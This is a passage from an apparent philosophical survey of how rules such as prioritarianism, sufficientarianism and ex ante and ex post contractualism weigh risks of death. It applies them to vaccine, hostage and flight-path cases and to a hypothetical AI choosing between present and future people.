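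Fleurbaey replies that caring whether future generations might fall below their ancestors resembles familiar ideas about sustainability, so past lives may have some relevance. One could also leave the dead out of the calculation, he suggests, but the ranking of future plans might then change as people die. He doubts that this would cause much inconsistency in practice, because few real choices affect only future generations.

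### Including the chances people had

An ex post evaluator can still care about fair chances by counting them as part of the outcome, as Broome suggested. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to Teresa's choice. She should compare two boys at 0.8 with one boy at 1 and another at 0.65 who had a fair chance of full sight. She might prefer the second outcome, but either way she would make the same choice with full information.

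*Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) suggests formulas for this. One formula multiplies the equally-distributed equivalent of each outcome by a factor that falls below 1 when people's expected levels are unequal. With square roots, the shared toss for two people still scores 0.5 and the toss that only one can win still scores 0.25, while giving the 1 outright to Ann scores 0.243. The formula therefore fits both Diamond's preference for tossing a coin and the preference for shared fates.

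Another of their formulas gives more weight in each outcome to people who had worse prospects. When applied to well-being in the test case, it helps the named victims, who have no prospect of surviving. But saving them under the square root would require giving someone who expected 0 about a million times the weight of someone who expected 30. If the AI spreads the risk over everyone, the extra weight goes to future people instead.

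*Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) studies such rules more generally, letting the value of an outcome depend on what might have happened instead. This allows more rules, but one that is rational and evaluates groups separately must still give up either some priority for the worst off or some respect for people's own preferences about risk.

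### Attitudes to risk and the scale of well-being

All these rules need a scale for comparing how well off people are in an outcome. In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2020), Fleurbaey and Zuber show that such comparisons can conflict with people's attitudes to risk even before anyone combines the comparisons into a social judgement. Suppose Ann and Ben care only about income, and both want more. Ann is cautious, so a sure 25 is exactly as good for her as an even chance of 100 or nothing. Ben is less cautious, so the gamble is better for him than the sure 25.

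1. Once the risk is over, attitudes to risk seem irrelevant, so Ann and Ben are equally well off whenever they have the same income.
2. If both take the gamble on the same coin toss, they are equally well off in each state. By dominance, Ann with the gamble is as well off as Ben with the gamble. The same reasoning applies to the sure 25.
3. The two options are equally good for Ann, so they must also be equally good for Ben, which contradicts the assumption that the gamble is better for him.

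One response is to give up dominance and value a gamble at the sure income that would be equally good for the person taking it. But suppose Ann has an even chance of an income of 121 or 1, which is as good for her as a sure 36, and Ben has an even chance of 100 or 0 on the same coin toss, which is as good for him as a sure 50. Ann then counts as worse off, although she will have more than Ben however the coin lands. Another response is to let people's attitudes to risk affect comparisons between them even when there is no risk, as Harsanyi's utilities do. The puzzle does not arise in the test case, where everyone's well-being is given directly, but a real AI would have to choose a scale for measuring it.

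### Making sure that people have enough

*Sufficientarianism* gives priority to people whose well-being is below a threshold that counts as enough. In the ex post version studied by Adler and colleagues, the first aim is to reduce the expected total shortfall below the threshold, with optional extra weight for deeper shortfalls. Well-being above the threshold only breaks ties. A tiny probability that someone falls below the threshold can therefore outweigh any benefit to people who already have enough.

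This does not give present people strong protection in the test case. If the threshold is 20, the act drops an expected 1,000 present people below it, from 60 to 0, and lifts an expected billion future people above it, from 0 to 60. The reduction in shortfall is again a million times the increase, so the AI must act in all three versions.

The verdict changes if the future people will have at least 30 whatever the AI does. They are then already above the threshold, so the AI may not cause even one expected death to improve their lives, however many of them there are. This holds even if the AI spreads the risk thinly over everyone alive. The view reaches this result without the extreme curve that ex post prioritarianism needs.

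Sufficientarianism, which gives absolute priority to people below a threshold, requires an extreme attitude to risk. Suppose the threshold is 20, and we can either give everyone 20 for certain or take a gamble that gives everyone 100, with a one-in-a-million chance that everyone gets 19 instead. The sufficientarian must choose the sure 20, although the gamble is far better for each person. Adler and colleagues prove that no rule with this absolute priority can respect ex ante Pareto, even when everyone faces the same risk. Such a rule would also forbid building a concert hall if one worker might die, unless the building reduced shortfalls elsewhere.

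Adler and colleagues consider only fixed populations. The obvious way to extend the variant to changing populations would be to count the shortfalls of whoever exists, since people who never exist have no shortfall. Creating 10^15 good lives would then reduce no shortfall, so the AI would have to hold back in all three versions.

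## When may a risk be imposed on one person for the sake of others?

Most of the rules discussed so far add up the gains and losses of different people, perhaps after weighting them, so enough small gains can outweigh a death. *Contractualism*, the theory the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does not add them up. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

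To apply this test, we compare a principle that permits the act with the alternatives, and ask what objections people could make to each. Someone may object only to what a principle would do to a person in her position. She may not appeal to the total effect on everyone, or to the number of others who share her objection. Her objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Roughly, we should find the strongest objection that any one person has to each principle, and choose the principle for which that objection is weakest.

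Scanlon's best-known example is about Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. We can save him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes while millions are watching. If we added up the viewers' disappointment, with enough viewers the total would outweigh Jones's pain. Scanlon compares Jones with one viewer at a time. No viewer stands to lose nearly as much as he does, so we must save him, however many people are watching.

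### Too strict or too permissive?

Jones's pain is certain, whereas useful activities usually create only a risk that someone will suffer. Elizabeth Ashford's example is air travel, where parts occasionally fall off planes and injure people on the ground. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) supposes that ten million people live under the flight paths and gain nothing from flying, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury in her lifetime. We should then expect about ten injuries, and at least one is almost certain.

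If we judge complaints ex post, we must ban flying, because someone who loses an arm to falling debris loses far more than any passenger would lose from a ban. The same reasoning rules out bridges, most road traffic and nearly everything else that helps many people but will foreseeably kill or maim a few. Ashford concluded that Scanlon's theory is extremely demanding. James (2012) reports in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that she took this to support utilitarianism, which no longer looks too demanding by comparison.

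Scanlon hoped to permit risky activities as long as people take reasonable precautions. James replies that, on the ex post view, the burden of taking more precautions is only another complaint to weigh against an early death, and can't outweigh it.

Judged ex ante, each person under the flight paths can complain only about a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who could no longer fly would lose more than that, so air travel is permissible. But in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried writes that the ex ante perspective "proves too little" and the ex post one "proves too much". She argues that the ex ante perspective leads back to aggregation. If risks and benefits fall evenly and people have ordinary attitudes to risk, the principles that give each person the best prospect are roughly those with the largest total expected benefit. Contractualists would then end up with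 cost-benefit analysis.

Scanlon first took the ex post view. In 1982 he considered a principle that a self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone, as Harsanyi's observer does. He argued that those who end up extremely badly off under this principle could still reasonably reject it if nobody would be nearly as badly off under an alternative. He later adopted the ex ante view, crediting an early version of a paper by Johann Frick.

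### The case for judging complaints by prospects

James, Frick and Rahul Kumar all defend the ex ante view. James gives the example of the rule that lets ambulances ignore ordinary traffic laws. The rule slightly increases everyone's risk of dying in a collision, but each of us has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day. We can therefore justify it to each person by pointing to her own prospects, without mentioning the total number of lives it saves.

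James does not think that this amounts to cost-benefit analysis, because on his view officials may add up costs and benefits only where nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks she herself bears. Whether a complaint is reasonable also depends on who is deciding. A driver who follows the rules may ignore the tiny risk of killing someone on one trip to the shop, but a regulator who can foresee thousands of such trips may have to take it into account.

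Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gives the most detailed defence. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one kind of vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, adds a scale on which full health is 10, life with one paralysed leg is 8 and death is 0.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected well-being of a child |
|---|---|---|
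| 1 | every child survives with one leg paralysed | 8 |
| 2 | each child separately has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed and 1,000 known children die | 10 for most, 0 for the thousand |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1 because it gives every child a better prospect. But he prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, because choosing vaccine 3 would leave each of the thousand doomed children 8 units worse off, while choosing vaccine 1 would leave each of the others only 2 units worse off. A utilitarian would prefer vaccine 3 to vaccine 1, because vaccines 2 and 3 both have an expected total of 9.99 million units and vaccine 1 has only 8 million. Ex ante contractualism therefore differs from cost-benefit analysis at least when some people's prospects are much worse than others'.

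Someone who judges ex post must choose vaccine 1 over vaccine 2 as well, because if the children get vaccine 2, about a thousand of them will almost certainly die of the virus. Frick replies by imagining that one child, Clara, is the only patient. We would give her vaccine 2 for her own sake, and if she died we could truthfully say that we had done our best for her. Adding 999,999 children with the same prospects changes nothing for Clara, and we can say the same to each of them. The near-certainty that some child will die does not strengthen any one child's complaint. Frick thinks the ex post view confuses knowing that some child will die with knowing of a particular child that she will die.

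Defenders of the ex post view can accept that Clara's case is like the larger one and draw the opposite conclusion. Parfit argued similarly about Tom and Ted, saying that we should be cautious on Tom's behalf whether or not Ted is there. These defenders can also distinguish the decision from the act. Deciding on vaccine 2 may have been reasonable given what we knew, but if Clara dies, she may still have a full complaint against what we did to her. Anyone who assumes that we must discount her complaint by the odds she once had is already assuming the ex ante view.

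The ex ante view also permits much larger risks than the one in Frick's example. On Rüger's scale, vaccine 2 would still give each child a better prospect than vaccine 1 if the risk of death were 19%. About 190,000 children would then die so that the rest could keep the use of both legs. Frick could reply that the scale must be wrong if we wouldn't accept that gamble for Clara alone. That is fair, but it makes the ex ante view no more reliable than our comparisons between a chance of death and a certain disability.

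### Lotteries that select a victim

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view because a rule can be in everyone's interests before it is applied and still seriously harm the few people it is applied to. Suppose a rule lets researchers choose a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. The resulting medical progress might improve everyone's prospects, even counting the small chance of being chosen. It seems that nobody could object to such a rule ex ante.

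Frick answers that we must be able to justify a policy to each person at every stage, given what we know at that stage, and not only at the start. Everyone has good prospects before the draw, but afterwards the researchers have to seize a particular woman who is certain to suffer, and they can't tell her that this is in her interests. Vaccine 2 involves no such stage, because after the injections nobody does anything further to the children who will die. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes the test as based on how risks are distributed at the moment of choice, whatever chances people had earlier.

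Frick's view is the opposite of Epstein and Segal's answer to the problem of Machina's mother. They hold that a loser's claim is weaker if the loser had a fair chance. On Frick's view, if an AI drew a thousand victims by lot from everyone alive, their earlier chance of escaping would not count, and the AI would have to justify killing them as if it had known from the start who they would be.

The test's implications are less clear if the killing follows automatically from the draw. If a machine both picked the subjects and experimented on them, the researchers would make only one decision, at a time when everyone still had good prospects. Frick could count the machine's operation as a separate stage, but he would then need to explain why a vaccine's failure in a particular child's body is not one too.

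James thinks that the objection to forced experiments comes from people's interest in controlling their own bodies, not from the probability of being chosen. He thinks this interest might prevail even if a lottery for such experiments were the only way to save millions of lives. His argument doesn't rely on stages, so it would also cover the automatic machine, but it requires a view about which interests are too important for expected benefits to outweigh.

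### Does the ex ante view add people up after all?

Rüger argues that the ex ante view reintroduces the adding that contractualists wanted to avoid. He first changes vaccine 3 so that doctors have tested the children and found exactly a thousand whom it can't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of who they are. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. If someone recovers the record, the view forbids the vaccine, although it would save and fail the same children as before.

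He then imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in individual glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. If he shoots at Zeta's box, he will kill her. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Contractualists of both kinds will save Zeta, because her loss of 10 is much greater than anyone else's loss of 0.5.

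Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the last one. Each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore requires you to let him kill whoever is in the last box to spare 25 people a much smaller injury.

The number of hostages determines which shot would give everyone better prospects. If there were 19 people in the thicker boxes, it would be better for everyone's prospects if the villain shot at those boxes. If there were 21, it would be better if he shot at the last box. But having 21 people rather than 19 would not change how much the person in the last box would lose, or make the disfigurement of each of the others any worse.

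Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating. On his account, additional hostages matter only because they reduce each person's own chance of being in the last box, so each hostage would choose the same option for her own sake. This describes the reasoning accurately and answers the charge that he is adding up different people's injuries. But it does not remove Rüger's worry, because the victim's protection still depends on the number of other people and on nobody knowing which box she is in.

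### Victims whose fate is already settled

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, keeps the ex ante view but denies that ignorance weakens a complaint. He uses a series of cases, most of them from Otsuka, in which a government must stop a disaster. If it uses one method, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The alternative puts forty million Californians at risk, in one of four ways.

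| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | a dust cloud kills the one person with a certain genetic weakness | 100% |
| Wheel | a truly random roulette wheel picks one person to die | 100% |
| Guns | each person separately faces a random 1 in 40 million chance of death | 63% |
| Gas | a random reaction kills everyone or nobody | 1 in 40 million |

In all four cases, each Californian has, as far as anyone knows, a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. But in Dust, a particular person already has the genetic weakness and is certain to die if the government releases the dust. On Steuwer's view, she has a full complaint against the release, which outweighs Bob's complaint about his leg. In the other three cases nobody is yet certain to die, so each person's complaint is tiny and the government may save Bob's leg.

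Steuwer explains the difference by imagining the president trying to justify the decision to the victim. In Dust, she can address one person, "the Californian with the genetic weakness", even if she doesn't know that person's name. In Wheel, she has no particular person to address, because nobody is yet "the Californian whom the ball will hit". Contractualists require that an act be justifiable to each person, not that anyone deliver the justification, so Steuwer sees no reason why not knowing the victim's name should matter.

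This would protect the person in the last glass box, and the thousand children whose test results the doctors had lost. But whether someone is protected then depends on whether an event is truly random. If the laws of physics determine where the wheel will stop, the victim is already a particular person, and Wheel is no different from Dust. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it has to assume they do.

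Steuwer also uses the series to criticise the ex post view. In Guns, it is possible that nobody will die, so giving anyone a full complaint seems excessive. He suggests that an ex post contractualist should give the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, a complaint discounted to 63%. The second worst-off would have a complaint discounted to 26%, the chance that at least two people die, and the third worst-off one discounted to 8%.

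In Gas, all forty million people live or die together, so each has a complaint discounted to 1 in 40 million. None of these complaints is nearly as strong as Bob's, so the ex post contractualist must permit the gas. Yet she forbids the wheel, although the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. If she adds up the forty million tiny complaints to forbid the gas, she will find it hard to explain why we shouldn't also add up the complaints of the football viewers.

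Zameska accepts that ex post contractualists can't treat equal expected losses alike, and thinks they shouldn't want to. Suppose a revolver has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and you must either fire it once at someone in front of you or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss of life is the same, but contractualists hold that we owe justification only to people who actually exist. If the box is empty and you fire the revolver, you will have risked someone's life for the sake of nobody. Zameska concludes that you should destroy the box.

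That gives the ex post contractualist a principled reason to reject equal treatment. The reason matters for future people who may never exist, but it doesn't explain the difference between Wheel and Gas, because all the Californians exist in both cases.

### Counting both the harm and the risk

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views. One of the problems he raises for the ex ante view comes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A field contains an unexploded mine that will seriously injure exactly one of the hundred labourers about to work there. Only you can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Since each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, each has a complaint one-tenth as strong as yours, so on the ex ante view you may stay in bed. This seems wrong, because you know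 that one of them will be injured, even though you don't know which one.

James tries to avoid this result without giving up the ex ante view. He treats the case as an easy rescue, in which each labourer faces a substantial chance of death while you face only a mild illness. That seems right for the mine case, but it means contractualists can't always compare complaints by multiplying each harm by its probability.

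On Suikkanen's combined view, people judge a principle by the lives they actually lead under it, as on the ex post view, but they can object to the risks they lived with as well as to the harms they suffered. In Frick's case, we would have to compare a child who was certain to lose the use of a leg with a child who died after running a very small risk. Suikkanen argues that his view can permit vaccine 2 and activities such as aviation while still protecting the labourer. How far it succeeds depends on how much weight the risks receive. If they count for little, the child who dies will still have the strongest complaint, but giving them a great deal of weight will bring the view close to the ex ante one.

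### When too many lives are at stake

Frick accepts that ex ante contractualism can protect one person too strongly. Suppose we can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of a hundred other miners from 3% to 1%. The safety measures would save two lives in expectation. But the trapped miner faces certain death, while each of the others would avoid only a 2% risk, so Frick would rescue him. With a thousand other miners, the safety measures would be expected to save twenty lives, but each miner's complaint would be no stronger than before.

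Frick thinks that beyond some number we should let the trapped miner die, and that contractualism alone can't explain why, so he adds a concern for the overall loss of life. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reaches a similar conclusion about preventive medicine, where saving the most lives can conflict with helping the people most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all.

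Rüger points out that an ex post contractualist could make the same concession. She could say that vaccine 1 minimises the strongest complaint, but that paralysing a leg in each of a million children is too great an overall loss. He also objects that a theory explains very little if we can override it whenever it gives the wrong answer. Allowing such overrides makes it harder to say how much protection Frick's view offers. If twenty expected deaths can outweigh the miner's complaint, that protection depends on how large a total loss must be to override an individual's complaint, which the miners example doesn't establish.

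### Compensation for those who lose

Kumar would permit air travel only if airlines take proper care and anyone injured by debris has a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain this claim. He considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel and loses an arm to debris. Suppose there are two possible schemes for the ten million people at risk. One pays each injured person $500,000, enough to make up for the injury. The other pays everyone 50 cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more.

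Each scheme is worth 50 cents to Jeb in expectation, so he has no ex ante reason to object to the second, and he should prefer it if the payment rises to a dollar. But it would be callous to tell him, after he has lost his arm, that the payment had settled the matter. Paying him both 50 cents in advance and $500,000 after an injury doesn't solve the problem, because in expectation that is worth no more than a dollar in advance.

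One could reply that people would insist on the larger payment because they are cautious or would be afraid of going without compensation. Endörfer answers that a big enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to everyone would cost $100 billion, whereas compensating the ten or so people who are injured would cost about $5 million. But contractualists can't object to the total cost, because they can consider only what each contributor pays, which might be very little if enough people contribute.

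Another reply is that we have a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. Frick's stage-by-stage test seems to support this, since refusing to help would be a new decision about a man we know is injured. According to Endörfer, a duty of emergency aid would leave Jeb far worse off than he needs to be. But if the duty is generous enough to make up for his injury, nobody ends up with a serious loss, so the ex post view no longer forbids air travel either, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

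This is convincing for injuries that money can make up for, but the advantage returns when the debris kills people. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view would then forbid the flights, unless they prevented a greater number of comparably serious harms. He suggests perhaps we should not fly over people's homes at all.

### Who benefits from the risk?

The argument about Clara works only when the people who bear a risk also stand to gain from it. Vaccine 2 and the ambulance rule meet this condition, and James, Kumar and Frick can permit them because both improve each person's prospects. Endörfer also permits the ambulances, but on the ex post ground that they prevent more deaths than they cause. Rüger would reject vaccine 2 on the basis of individual complaints alone.

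The people under the flight paths gain nothing from the planes. The ex ante view still permits the flights, because each person's complaint about a small chance of injury is weaker than the complaint of someone who would have to give up flying. Steuwer likewise permits the roulette wheel, although it exposes the Californians to a risk of death for the sake of Bob's leg. Kumar adds the conditions about care and compensation. Endörfer permits such risks only if the victims can receive enough compensation or the activity prevents a greater number of comparably serious harms.

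In the test case, the act puts present people at risk entirely for the benefit of others. The AI can't justify the act to any of them by saying it was best for that person. It can justify the act only by showing that someone else would have a stronger complaint if it did nothing.

### How strong are present people's complaints?

The strength of a present person's complaint is what she stands to lose, discounted as each view allows. The ex post figures below follow Steuwer's suggestion and show the complaint of whoever ends up worst off.

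| Version | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Known-victims | 60 for each of the thousand named people | 60 |
| Independent-risk | 0.0000075 for each present person | about 60 |
| Shared-risk | 0.0000075 for each present person | 0.0000075 |

The ex ante figures are based on Frick's view that a victim has a full complaint only if we know who she is or could easily find out. Otherwise, she can complain only about her 1 in 8 million chance of death.

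Ex post, the independent-risk version is almost as objectionable as killing named people. At least one person is almost certain to die, so the worst-off person's complaint keeps nearly its full strength, as do the complaints of the next several hundred people. The thousandth worst-off person has only about an even chance of dying, which reduces their complaint to about 30, and the 1,100th person's complaint is well below 1. In the shared-risk version, as in Gas, the worst-off person dies only if everyone does, so their complaint is discounted as much as it is ex ante.

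On Steuwer's own view, the answer for the independent-risk version depends on how the deaths come about. If the AI releases a chemical that will kill about a thousand people with an unknown genetic weakness, each of those people already has a complaint of 60. If the deaths depend on truly random events, every present person has a complaint of 0.0000075.

Other forms of the ex post view disagree about the shared risk. Zameska starts from one that does not discount harms for improbability, which would give each of the 8 billion present people a complaint of 60. Endörfer discounts only harms that are not foreseeable, and he explains foreseeability in two ways. In the simplest case, a harm is foreseeable if each of n people has about a 1 in n chance of suffering it. Each present person's risk is a thousand times larger than that, so by this standard the complaint remains 60. He also says that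 it must be nearly certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. Here that chance is 1 in 8 million, so by this standard the complaint is discounted to 0.0000075.

Compensation can't weaken any of these complaints, because the victims are dead. But contractualists can also object to the kind of conduct that a principle permits, such as unfair treatment or threats to someone's autonomy, and this might strengthen the complaints. Kumar distinguishes these objections from those about what people gain or lose. A named person whom the AI kills might have an objection to its conduct in addition to the loss of 60 units.

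A complaint of 0.0000075 is extremely weak if judged by well-being alone. One 8-millionth of a good eighty-year life is a little over five minutes, less than each viewer would miss if the station interrupted the football to save Jones.

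## Do the claims of future people outweigh those of present people?

If the AI in the test case holds back, each of 10^15 future people misses out on a slightly better chance of a good life, and each could complain about that. Philosophers also put this in terms of *claims*, where a person's claim to an act is as strong as the complaint she would have if nobody performed it. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* describes longtermism as centrally based on adding up the moral importance of individuals. Curran asks what happens to future people's claims if we don't add them up, or do so only within limits, and concludes that most of these claims are extremely weak.

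### Ten patients or a hundred million people

In Curran's example from the first section, a philanthropist named Arthur can save ten patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to 100 million people, saving 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that Arthur must save the patients whether we judge claims ex ante or ex post, and whether we allow partial aggregation or none.

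The ex ante view without aggregation compares individual claims one pair at a time. Each patient has a claim to be saved from near-certain death, while each of the other people can claim only a reduction of one in 2 million in her risk of dying. Each patient's claim is stronger, so this view favors the patients.

Partial aggregation allows weaker claims to be added together against a stronger one only if they are *relevant* to it, meaning strong enough by comparison. Ten people's claims to be saved from quadriplegia may together outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, but no number of claims to be saved from a headache can. Applying this view to risk requires deciding whether a tiny risk of death is more like quadriplegia or more like a headache.

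Curran answers with a test based on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's account of relevance. Voorhoeve starts from the idea that we may give our own interests some extra weight. You may refuse to give up your life to save a stranger, even if the stranger has more to lose, but you may not let her die to avoid a sore throat. On Curran's test, a claim to avoid one harm is relevant to someone else's claim to avoid a greater harm only if you would be allowed to avoid the lesser harm yourself and let the other person suffer the greater one.

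She applies this to Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road. Nobody else can help, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people think he must cross. A tiny risk of death is therefore not relevant to a near-certain death, and the 100 million small claims don't count against the patients' claims.

This is persuasive about Harry, but the test considers only one rescuer at a time. Suppose the ten patients would survive only if all 100 million people crossed such a road, each at a separate one in 2 million risk of dying. About fifty would die, and it is much less clear that they would all be obliged to cross. Some people also think they may permissibly refuse to enter a low-risk death lottery to save someone. Curran is not sure she shares that intuition, and gives more weight to how we treat risk in everyday situations.

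### Why it matters whether people would die together

The research at first looks better when judged ex post. If Arthur doesn't fund it, it seems that fifty more people will die, and whoever they are, their claims are as strong as the patients'. Curran accepts this argument if the risks to the 100 million people are independent, because Arthur can then reasonably expect the research to save about fifty of them.

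But an AI catastrophe of the kind she describes would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so no possible outcome has fifty deaths. There are 100 million claims to be saved from death, and we must discount each by how unlikely the research is to make a difference. Each claim then has one two-millionth of its full strength, as on the ex ante view, so if we don't aggregate claims, Arthur must again treat the patients.

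A reply in a forum discussion of the Global Priorities Institute version of Curran's paper explains why a complaint that is supposed to concern how things turn out should still be discounted when the harm is unlikely. Suppose curing someone's terrible migraine creates a 1 in 100 billion chance that a bystander will die. Without discounting, we would have to compare a migraine with a death and leave the migraine untreated.

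With partial aggregation, Curran's answer depends on what Arthur could say to the patients. If the risks were separate, he could tell them that he expected more people to die if he saved them. He couldn't say this if everyone would die together, because he would be almost certain that the research would save nobody. Harry's case applies here too, since none of us could refuse to save a life in order to avoid a one in 2 million chance of dying.

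On Curran's view, expected numbers of deaths matter only as evidence of what will probably happen, and here they are not good evidence of that. This explains why she treats the two kinds of risk so differently. But she gives people a weaker claim to protection when they would all die at once, and anyone especially averse to catastrophe will think their claim should be stronger.

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* uses a more lopsided example. Giving 100 million people a cheap pill would remove each person's 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead cure one patient who already has the disease. Ex ante evaluation favors curing the patient. Ex post evaluation favors the pill if the risks are independent, but it favors curing the patient if the disease would strike either everyone or nobody.

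In both works, she assumes that future people's claims count as much as anyone's, and in the second she also assumes a fixed population size. Future people's claims are weak only because we have so little control over the distant future.

### An ex ante argument for bednets

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, reaches a similar conclusion by a purely ex ante route. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, and the alternative is a donation that slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. The argument has three steps:

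1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones, as the case of Jones and the football viewers shows.
2. They should treat chances of harm in the same way. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either her risk or all of theirs. Her claim probably outweighs theirs, although helping them would save two lives in expectation and helping her only half a life.
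3. Bednets substantially reduce the risk of death for some people, while work against extinction reduces it by a tiny amount for a great many.

Rethink Priorities allows limited aggregation, so that 1,000 people with a 49% chance of death could outweigh one person with a 50% chance. It also makes an exception for AI. Contractualism would favour reducing AI risk over bednets if the risk to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it by enough. Rethink Priorities considers this unlikely for most donors, partly because a common estimate is that efforts against extinction might reduce the risk by one in 10,000.

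The third step is the weakest, because bednets also give each person only a small chance of escaping death. A commenter on the article imagines Mary, who has a fatal disease that costs $1 billion to cure. If we compare claims one at a time, each American should pay about $3 to save her, since nobody's loss of $3 compares with her death. But $3 would also buy roughly one bednet, which on the commenter's assumptions has about a 0.3% chance of saving an unusually vulnerable person, and a much smaller chance on average. So no recipient has a claim nearly as strong as Mary's, even though a billion dollars' worth of nets might save tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

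Fischer suggests treating small risks of death as relevant when weighed against certain death, or comparing only the options that a donor seriously considers. The first suggestion would let the donor choose the bednets, but it undermines the argument against prioritizing future people, because their small claims could then be relevant too. The second doesn't explain why the donor shouldn't help Mary if they have considered her. Fischer admits that the ex ante view's treatment of such cases is "bad but not a dealbreaker", since he thinks every moral theory has serious problems.

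### Can enough weak claims become decisive?

Curran's example starts with a very low risk, whereas the long-term risk from asteroids, for instance, may be high. She replies that the claims are weak whatever the initial risk, because an act that barely changes the probability of a disaster does little for anyone. In the test case, future people already have an even chance of merely neutral lives, yet each person's claim is only 0.00006, because the AI can improve that person's chance by only one in a million.

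She allows exceptions where we can affect the future with confidence, for example by leaving money in trust, and where people expect to be badly off and so may deserve extra weight. The extra weight makes little difference in the test case. With the square-root weighting, a small gain to someone at 30 counts about 1.4 times as much as the same gain to someone at 60.

Future people may have only weak claims to an act that reliably benefits them if it does little for each person. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) gives the example of Lisa, who can spend $1 million on saving one life or on a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years. Even if the foundation is certain to help a million people, none of them has a claim strong enough to compete with that of the person who would otherwise die.

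Longtermists can reply that ordinary moral restrictions no longer apply when enough is at stake. For example, we may lie to a murderer to save ten people. Heikkinen answers that such examples work because each of the ten has more to lose than the person we lie to. Letting someone die so that nobody in the history of the universe ever broke a fingernail would be very different, however large the total harm prevented. This answer works against benefits that are small in themselves, but future people in the test case stand to gain whole good lives, though their chances of doing so are small.

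That difference suggests another objection, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk. We could decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. A future person's possible loss of a good life would then be relevant to a patient's death, and future people's discounted claims, added together, would outweigh the patients' claims by sheer number.

Curran responds with the example of a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a lot of time, but it carries a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If we decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability, the passengers' convenience is not relevant to a death, so we must forbid the route however small the risk.

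This is a good reason not to judge relevance only before discounting, but it doesn't show that we should judge it only afterwards. We could count a claim as relevant if it is comparable either before or after discounting. The flights would then be permissible because the islander's discounted claim is about as weak as the passengers' claims, and we could still add up small chances of death and weigh them against certain deaths. This rule would need its own defence, and Curran would object that it lets Arthur abandon ten people when he expects to save no one.

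Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, also defends partial aggregation but rejects its most popular ex ante and ex post versions. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk that many people will suffer serious harm rather than prevent a few people from certainly suffering the same harm.

### Volcanoes, climate change and broken glass

If weak claims can't add up, we may also have to neglect disasters that governments clearly ought to prepare for. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. We can either remove the danger with an expensive engineering project or pay to treat Donald, a patient who will otherwise die. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but the city's inhabitants would live or die together. Her reasoning about Arthur therefore favours treating Donald, both ex ante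 and ex post.

She calls this a hard bullet to bite and offers the ex post contractualist two ways to avoid it. One is to judge a whole programme of disaster prevention at once. A single project probably saves nobody, but with enough projects we can expect to save someone, whose claim is then almost undiscounted.

If each volcano carries an independent 0.05% risk, a programme would have to cover about 2,400 volcanoes to have a 70% chance of preventing even one fatal eruption. Curran admits that even a 70% chance would not satisfy a contractualist who rejects all aggregation, because a claim discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. Partial aggregation could help, since such claims are surely relevant to his. She also notes that a useless project could be justified simply by adding it to a successful programme.

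Her other reply is that we know how to protect people from many natural disasters. Earthquake-resistant buildings save lives whenever an earthquake comes, so the longer they stand, the more likely they are to have helped someone. We can't say the same of most attempts to influence the distant future, because we doubt whether they work at all.

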